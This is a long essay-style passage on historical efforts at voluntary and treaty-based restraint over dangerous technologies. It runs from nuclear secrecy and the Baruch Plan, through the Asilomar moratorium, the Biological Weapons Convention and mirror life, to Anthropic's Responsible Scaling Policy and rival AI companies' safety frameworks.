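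France was falling to Germany as Breit wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence told him he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The rules had also improved. Authors no longer had to rely on each other's silence, because nearly all important American physics papers went through a few editors, and they could still claim to have been first. Journals joined the scheme voluntarily, but authors who wanted to publish in them were nearly bound by it.

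Withholding papers is weaker evidence that rivals can restrain themselves. By 1940 the physicists who did so wanted to keep their work from an enemy, and many went on to help build the bomb.

Withholding papers also drew attention to the secret work. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, looked through Western journals early in 1942 and noticed that papers on fission were no longer appearing. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

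It is unclear how much Flerov's letter mattered. A review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books emphasises espionage. Soviet intelligence had a copy of a British report that a bomb was feasible and information about a German project, which led Stalin to think seriously about resuming research. This intelligence might well have been enough without Flerov. But his inference shows a difficulty with secret restraint, since a sudden silence from experts can reveal how important their subject has become.

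### Why a promise with inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946, five months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three industrial executives. Their work is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

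In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected their first idea, a treaty in which every country promised not to make atomic bombs and inspectors checked that they kept the promise. Much of the work needed for nuclear power is also needed for a bomb. A country could therefore mine uranium and make plutonium legally, and only its good faith would stop it from going further. Its rivals would know this, and fear of a surprise attack would give them a reason to start secret programmes of their own.

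Inspectors would not remove this fear. One type of uranium plant would need 300 inspectors to check workers of every rank, the instruments and the accounts. They would need to know as much as the people they were watching, since nobody can look for a factory whose working principle they have never heard of. But skilled scientists would not want a job spent auditing and looking for bad faith. Barnard and colleagues called the inspectors' motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They also expected Americans to resent inspections as much as anyone would, since each one would cast doubt on the host country's honesty.

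The report did not reject inspection altogether. Its aim was to reduce what inspectors had to find.

### Ownership as an alarm

Barnard and colleagues proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run everything intrinsically dangerous, including uranium mines, plants that enrich uranium or make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers and small research reactors, as well as some power reactors under licence. The group thought this division was practical because atomic energy could not be released on a large scale without uranium.

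An inspector would no longer have to discover what a country meant to do with its uranium. Under the plan, only the Authority could lawfully open a uranium mine, so anyone else who opened one would be breaking the treaty, whatever purpose they claimed. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light".

Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose one country in 50 is secretly making a bomb, and ordinary inspectors find something suspicious in 90% of guilty countries but also in 10% of innocent ones. After a suspicious finding, the chance that the country is guilty is only 16%, which is a poor basis for sanctions or war. Now suppose the suspicious finding is an unauthorised mine, which inspectors still find in 90% of guilty countries but in only one in 1,000 innocent ones. The chance of guilt is then 95%.

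The plan also prepared for a country seizing the plants on its territory. The Authority would spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that other countries could respond by seizing those on their own territory. It would keep stocks small and, where possible, mix them with substances that made them unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a country might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from material diverted from one of the safer power reactors.

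The Acheson–Lilienthal plan is probably the clearest attempt in the nuclear case to design a rule for fallible states. It would have limited what states could gain by cheating rather than depending on their honesty. It would also have given scientists at the proposed Atomic Development Authority interesting work, so that monitoring would be partly a by-product of research. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on a ban without international inspectors.

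But the warning would only give other countries time to respond. If one country seized the plants on its territory, its neighbours would have to seize theirs and start a new race, and in a crisis each might rush to seize its plants first. The plan also assumed that the Authority would keep correctly redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work as the technology changed.

### Baruch's penalties and the problem of going first

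President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. OSTI's *International Control* explains that the consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch kept most of their plan but added specific penalties.

In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violations. The five great powers could normally veto such measures in the Security Council. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for these violations because a country that seized a plant might make a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

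He also proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and punishments were in place. Until then, the United States would release information in stages.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse. The American ambassador, Smith, reported from Moscow that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Under this plan, the only country with bombs would have to give them up in return for a promise from a country that had none.

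Each side had reason to fear going first. If the Americans disarmed first, a secret Soviet programme could give the Soviet Union a nuclear monopoly. If the Soviet Union let foreigners survey and run its uranium industry before the Americans disarmed, the United States could find an excuse to stop halfway and keep its bombs. By then the Soviet Union would have halted its own programme and given up the veto.

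Splitting an exchange into small stages can limit what either side loses if the other cheats. If each side hands over a tenth of what it has promised at a time, a cheat gains at most a tenth. But knowledge of how to build a bomb cannot be taken back, and a country's first few bombs matter far more than the next hundred, so the exchange could not be split evenly.

According to Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. When the Americans complained that Soviet proposals lacked international control, Stalin approved an offer of inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and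 Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented their adoption.

Baruch's critics blame the plan's failure on the penalties he proposed and his attack on the veto. His tone may have done some harm, but it cannot explain the Soviet bomb programme, because Stalin had ordered a crash effort ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

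Gromyko's judgement combines a claim about motive with one about the situation, which makes the two hard to separate. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) likewise cites Stalin's refusal to limit Soviet sovereignty when he was close to having a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. They find that the two countries had conflicting interests around the world and had increasingly distrusted each other since early 1945, and that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had.

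Judgement mattered too, because the Americans thought they had time. Barnard and colleagues expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb after about three and a half.

### Two ways of renouncing the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 led some American officials and scientists to demand a much larger weapon. A hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium. Because deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, the bomb's power had no obvious limit. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

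The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the odds of developing a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even, but no member present favoured going ahead. In the same report, the committee still recommended more work on tactical atomic weapons and urged the Commission to study how to expand production of bomb material.

They disagreed about the form of the promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex in favour of an unqualified commitment. They wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", because its dangers to humanity wholly outweighed any military advantage. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but did not think an American programme would deter it. If the Soviet Union used one, they argued, the United States could do comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs.

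In terms of the earlier games, they were claiming that a side that held back alone would lose little. If that is right, a side can reasonably commit to restraint on its own, even if it doesn't trust the other.

Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other countries to join a solemn pledge not to develop it. The full committee described their position as a commitment conditional on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi said this condition could be checked without inspectors, because nobody could be confident in a hydrogen bomb without exploding one, and other countries could probably detect the test. Such a test resembled the "red light" of 1946 because it would be obvious whatever reason the country gave.

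There were good objections to both annexes. A country could do years of secret design work before a test revealed it. A Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb might frighten American allies even if American atomic bombs could do as much damage. Acheson, by then Secretary of State, reportedly asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. Teller had argued in 1945 that if such a weapon was possible, Americans could delay it only by some years.

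The Commission told the president that it could not settle the question itself, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

Nobody had asked the Soviet government for a pledge. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the United States and the Soviet Union may have missed a great opportunity for workable arms control, since neither ever raised an alternative with the other. A review in the same magazine of McGeorge Bundy's history of nuclear policy adds that Rabi wanted to build the hydrogen bomb only if an attempt at agreement failed. Both opponents of the bomb and those who wanted it as soon as possible disregarded this idea.

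### What the Soviet Union was doing

Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb began before Truman decided to pursue one. Soviet intelligence was asking about a superbomb in October 1945, and in 1948 Andrei Sakharov joined a group studying one. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that he had no doubt a Soviet superweapon was vital for his country and for the balance of power. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* compares him with his American counterparts, who also justified their work by the danger of the other side having a monopoly.

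The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. A month later Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, ordered every effort to finish a Soviet design, citing evidence of American tests. American testing therefore had some influence on the pace of the Soviet programme, though that programme was already well under way.

In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a device that Sakharov called the "layer cake". It was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb (Wellerstein and Geist, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, 2017). But according to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel judged that fusion supplied no more than 20% of the energy. The museum dates the first Soviet hydrogen bomb in the megaton range to November 1955. For that reason, *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) puts the American lead at three years for comparable designs, rather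 than the often cited ten months.

These dates allow a rough test of the committee's advice. The American test came 33 months after Truman's decision. If the United States had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken equally long, it would have tested a hydrogen bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet test of November 1955. It would have had a large stock of atomic bombs in the meantime. This supports Herbert York's view in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advice Truman overruled now appears to have been basically correct.

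The calculation could be wrong in either direction. An American programme that started late might have taken longer to find the right design, or gone faster under pressure. The Soviet Union might have taken longer without an American test to spur it on. Truman also didn't know any of these dates.

York argues that American restraint would have been fairly safe. Whether the Soviet Union would have copied it is a separate question, and Sakharov thought it would not. In a passage quoted by EncycloSearch, he wrote that the Soviet side would have seen an American renunciation "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity". Either way, he wrote, it would have avoided the trap and exploited the stupidity.

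Sakharov's testimony is valuable because he worked inside the programme, later became a leading critic of nuclear testing and had no obvious reason to flatter Teller. He could not have known everything Stalin might have done. But if he was right, the Soviet Union resembled the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' unequal race, who speeds up whether or not the leader does. American restraint would then have done little good as an example, but Fermi and Rabi's plan could at least have exposed Soviet cheating.

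People as different as Truman and Sakharov acted out of fear of a rival's monopoly, so the situation explains much of the outcome. Stalin's determination to have the weapon probably also mattered. Poor judgement best explains why the Americans didn't ask the Soviets for an agreement, since a refusal would have done them little harm and they would have learned something from it.

Even the unqualified promise turned out to have conditions. After Teller's work in 1951 showed that a hydrogen bomb was feasible, Oppenheimer reversed his position, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build one, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said the committee had told the Commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, but his questioner pointed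 out that the annex he had signed said "never".

Later attempts to limit testing give some support to Fermi and Rabi's approach. In March 1958 Nikita Khrushchev announced a unilateral halt to Soviet nuclear tests. The United States and Britain went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after six months. An informal moratorium followed, but the Soviet Union broke it in 1961. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside their borders. They went on testing underground, but none of them has tested in the atmosphere since.

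## Biology: the recombinant DNA moratorium, the Biological Weapons Convention and gene-edited babies

Under the 1963 test ban, countries could detect each other's nuclear explosions from a distance, but a biological experiment is often undetectable even from the building next door. Even so, biologists seem to have kept an informal promise, made in 1974, to put off certain experiments, while the Soviet Union secretly broke a formal treaty on biological weapons that it had helped to sponsor.

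### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. By 1973 biologists could insert such DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the DNA as it multiplied. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off one of his own experiments after colleagues objected to it.

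Berg's committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee advised caution, but not a halt, for work with other animal DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee and devise guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

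The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on a risk that had not been demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique and had as much to gain as anyone from continuing the experiments.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this is hard to prove. But academic biologists gain little from experiments they don't publish, and publishing one of these would have revealed that they had broken the moratorium. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939. Unlike the physicists, who continued their experiments and tried to hide the results, the biologists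 stopped theirs and publicly explained why.

### Matching containment to risk

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Time magazine reported that 134 scientists attended, while the National Library of Medicine gives the number as 150. Some lawyers also attended and warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They set out four levels of containment.

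| Level of risk | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that can be assessed accurately and should be slight | Ordinary practice in a clinical laboratory |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the organism more harmful | Restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Some likelihood of an organism that could cause disease or ecological damage | Air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened microbes |
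| High | Potentially severe harm to laboratory workers or the public | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened microbes |

The weakened microbes were the most original safeguard. Participants realised that they could breed bacteria barely able to survive outside a laboratory, which might make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. A weakened microbe still offers protection when another safeguard fails, for example because a tired technician forgets a step.

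Some experiments remained off limits, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. Berg and colleagues expected the standards to be strictest at the start and to change with the evidence. They acknowledged that almost nobody knew how well laboratory bacteria survived outdoors, and that molecular biologists did not usually do the experiments needed to find out.

In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar scheme, and scientists had to follow them to keep their NIH funding. Within two years, the pause had become a binding rule. Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval.

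The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. The rules had delayed some harmless research. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. His judgment is too harsh, since the signatories had said they didn't know how large the risk was, and the pause was partly meant to find out.

### Why the pause held

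Few laboratories could do the work, and most of the scientists knew each other or each other's supervisors. The pause was also short, lasting seven months for most of the research. Both made a breach less likely. If each of 20 laboratories has a 0.1% chance of breaking the pause in any month, the chance that at least one does so within seven months is 13%. With 200 laboratories it is 75%, and with the original 20 over ten years it is 91%.

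A scientist who broke the pause would also have had a good deal to lose. Colleagues reviewed scientists' papers and grant applications, and the government paid for most of their work, so anyone who defied the pause in 1974 could expect to be asking the NIH for money in 1975. Because the letter had asked for a meeting and for guidelines, scientists who disliked the pause could see how it would end, and could argue for lighter rules at Asilomar instead of defying it.

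So many conditions favoured restraint in this case that we can't tell from it which were essential. The temptation to go ahead was also modest, since most laboratories stood to lose only priority on a few papers by waiting. No army was demanding the results, and no company yet depended on them.

However, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. The Asilomar statement mentions industry only briefly, as a place where serious problems might arise later. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, and bills to extend them to everyone failed in Congress. Most companies said they would comply voluntarily.

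Critics also objected that the scientists had left out the public, who would share the risk of an accident. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers had kept biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left the most political questions to others. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, calls the meeting a watershed whose broader implications remain controversial.

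Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that the scientists had less to fear from the public than some of them thought. In July 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of ordinary residents to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards, and the city made those rules law. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the city's law also covered private laboratories.

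### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned the use of biological weapons in war, but not their development or stockpiling.

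The phrase about peaceful justification was necessary because vaccine makers have to grow dangerous microbes. But it made the ban depend on a government's intentions. An inspector who found a tank of bacteria would have had to work out what it was for. The same difficulty led the Acheson–Lilienthal group to reject a promise backed by inspectors.

The convention did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union refused to admit them, and American officials doubted that inspections could find a small weapons laboratory among thousands of legitimate ones. They also thought inspections mattered little, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, whatever other countries did. The reasoning was that nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary, and that biological weapons might give weaker countries a cheap way to threaten the United States.

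The United States made this commitment unilaterally and mostly kept it. The army destroyed its stocks and turned its main laboratory over to defensive and medical research. The exception was a small store of shellfish toxin that CIA staff kept against the president's order. Its existence became public in 1975.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council if it suspects another member of cheating. The Soviet Union had a veto there, so it could have blocked an investigation of itself.

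### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme before it signed the treaty, and expanded it enormously afterwards. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which did weapons work under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The army and the agriculture ministry ran their own programmes. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole effort employed about 60,000 people at its height.

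An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected a nearby military laboratory. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, considered the meat explanation plausible for much of the 1980s. He and his colleagues could not go to Sverdlovsk until after the Soviet Union collapsed. They then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died further along the same line.

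The fatal accident in Sverdlovsk, a large city, did not settle whether the Soviet Union was cheating. The clearest evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute and defected to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the treaty was signed. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, before foreigners had seen Russia's main military laboratories.

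### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. If his account is right, the Soviet Union was like the hunter who leaves his post because he is sure that the others have already left theirs.

The United States may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about secret American weapons work, hoping to make the Soviet Union waste money. It isn't clear how much weight Soviet leaders gave this information. They already had plenty of reasons to be suspicious, not least that they were cheating and might expect others to do the same.

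Other motives had nothing to do with American behaviour. Soviet genetics had lagged for decades after Stalin backed the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko. In the early 1970s a leading biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, won money for modern molecular biology by telling the leadership that it had military uses. Biopreparat then came to employ tens of thousands of people, whose jobs depended on the threat.

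In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation to the American sites he had thought were still making weapons. He found some abandoned and others converted to ordinary uses, and he concluded that the American programme had ended. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying it had not. An earlier visit might therefore have corrected an honest mistake without persuading the officials who had come to need the Soviet programme. Nixon's promise was true but did little to reassure Moscow, which is a reason to want inspections in both directions.

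Members of the convention later tried to add inspections. After more than six years of negotiation, they had a draft protocol of about 200 pages, under which governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets, and the talks collapsed.

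The first American objection is serious, but it proves less than the United States thought. Even an inspector with only a modest chance of finding a secret laboratory makes cheating riskier, and inspections let honest countries show that they are honest. The second objection was partly about the interests of American drug companies, which had become much more valuable since 1972. In 2006 the members gave the convention a support unit with a staff of three. The body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty has a staff of about 500 and has verified the destruction of every stockpile its members declared, though Syria still kept some of its weapons back.

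### One scientist against a norm

The Soviet violation required a state and thousands of workers. In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third baby was born the following year. Edits made so early can pass to a person's children, so most countries with a relevant policy prohibited them. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 had said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed.

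He Jiankui needed a small team, some patients and a fertility clinic to produce gene-edited twins. The edits had little medical purpose, because clinics could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. The edits also seem to have worked badly. Neither twin got the exact natural variant that they were meant to copy, and one apparently kept a normal version of the gene.

He Jiankui probably acted from both bad motives and bad judgement. A court in Shenzhen found in December 2019 that he and two colleagues had forged an ethics approval and sought fame and profit. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). But he also announced the births in public and seems to have expected praise, which suggests he didn't think he had done anything shameful. His case therefore probably fits the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic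 of many well-meaning people acts, only in part.

Several American scientists had known of the plan beforehand. Some told him privately that it was a mistake, but none stopped it or made it public. In 1974 it had helped that biologists knew what their colleagues were doing, but in 2018 those who knew of the plan had no obvious place to report it. A World Health Organization committee later recommended creating a confidential way to raise such concerns.

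Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade clinics to alter the genes of embryos used for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty, so the court had to convict He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence. In December 2020 China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

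In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, among them Paul Berg, called for a moratorium of perhaps five years on creating gene-edited children. They asked governments rather than laboratories to commit to it. Governments never adopted a common moratorium, although existing national bans remain.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Every known organism uses the same form of each main type, such as right-handed DNA. Mirror life would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop them.

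Nobody has made a mirror organism. Glickstein and four colleagues at RAND (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that doing so could become possible in ten to thirty years.

In December 2024 a group of scientists asked in the journal *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post from that month, adds that the scientists' request covered even experiments under the tightest security, and that they asked funders not to pay for such work. As in 1974, the people asking for restraint included some whose own research was affected. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror life and gave it up after studying the risks.

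According to slides from the National Academies, the group wanted research on mirror molecules for medicines to continue, along with attempts to build ordinary cells from scratch. Mirror molecules can last longer in the body than natural ones, which makes them promising as drugs, and they cannot reproduce.

Participants at a 2025 meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar also signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly ruled out severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, whereas UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of a possible catastrophe.

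Agreement is wide but not complete. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that some short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. He expects mirror organisms to be far less dangerous than drug-resistant germs. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* mentions researchers who doubt that a moratorium is wise so long before anyone knows whether mirror life is feasible. At a 2026 workshop of the National Academies, individual speakers called for research to narrow the disagreement between experts.

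Perrin may be right about the antibiotics, but they would not protect wild plants and animals. The Asilomar method of starting with strict rules and adjusting them with experience may not work here either. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that adaptive rules offer little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

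### From a request to a rule

The United States has since turned part of the request into a binding rule. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The prohibition is in a footnote to the policy's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more harmful.

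Scientists applying for federal money must state in writing whether their work falls under the definition, and a review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say it doesn't each year. If funded work unexpectedly turns out to meet the definition, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current funding, and both they and their employers can be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. The risk to employers gives universities their own reason to watch their scientists, much as Madison wanted officials to watch each other.

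One provision may work against the others. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work faces the same loss of funding, even if the failure was an honest mistake. Someone who notices the problem a month late therefore has a reason to keep quiet. The aviation reporting system is designed to avoid giving people such a reason.

Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the policy doesn't bind institutions without federal funding. It only encourages them to follow equivalent rules, though ignoring those rules could count against a later application for funding. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law. A future president could also withdraw the policy. Agencies had until January 2027 to finish putting it into effect.

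It also leaves open how close to a mirror organism a laboratory may come. Many scientists see a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in every cell, as an important step toward a mirror organism. Some want to make one because it could produce mirror drugs more cheaply. Sebastian Oehm, a co-founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the limit should not be set just before the final bad outcome, because exceeding it even slightly would then put the world at risk. An earlier limit would leave more room for mistakes but rule out more useful research, so it would probably have fewer supporters.

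Some have suggested banning mirror bacteria through the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention already forbids making one as a weapon, since it covers biological agents whatever their origin, but it does not forbid a scientist from making one out of curiosity. A ban added to the convention would still have no inspectors to check compliance.

Kalra and colleagues think some people may try to create mirror life anyway, because they reject the warnings, believe they could control the organism or want it as a weapon. They still recommend that the United States commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. This makes sense if the danger is as great as they fear, because a second mirror organism would not protect against the first. The country that held back would therefore lose nothing, as in Grace's suicide race.

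Nixon's renunciation was of the same kind, and the Soviet government thought it was a trick. Kalra and colleagues want American scientists to share research and risk assessments openly with other countries, above all China, partly to make promises of restraint easier to believe. There has been some progress on this. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is drafting recommendations for governments, and its four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. In an earlier paper, Carnegie proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation.

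## AI companies' safety pledges: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its rivals' policies

AI companies have already tried the approach that Carnegie suggests for mirror life, in which voluntary commitments prepare the way for regulation. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It withdrew that promise in February 2026.

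### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

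Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

The conditions concerned Anthropic's own models and not its rivals' behaviour, so this looked like a unilateral commitment. But a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out this exception.

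The second version, in October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gave little indication of this change and referred to "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

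### Four ways it might have worked

Anthropic (2026) later explained how it had hoped the policy would reduce risk. Requiring safeguards before a model could launch would make staff hurry to build them, and other companies would copy the policy, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". If a model crossed a threshold, this evidence would help persuade companies and governments that the danger was real. Anthropic also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time the necessary safeguards were too hard for one company to put in place alone.

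Of the hopes for voluntary restraint, the race to the top relies least on people's consciences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how it works in hiring. He asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

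### What the policy achieved

The internal pressure seems to have worked. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards, including separate AI systems, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It acted because it could no longer rule out that its models were dangerous, though it had no proof that they were.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. That work required many departments to cooperate. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into working products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked. Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

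Other companies copied the policy, and Williams and Freund count eleven with similar frameworks. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require such documents. Anthropic reasonably counts this among the policy's successes, but the laws it helped inspire mostly require companies to publish and follow their own rules, which the companies can rewrite.

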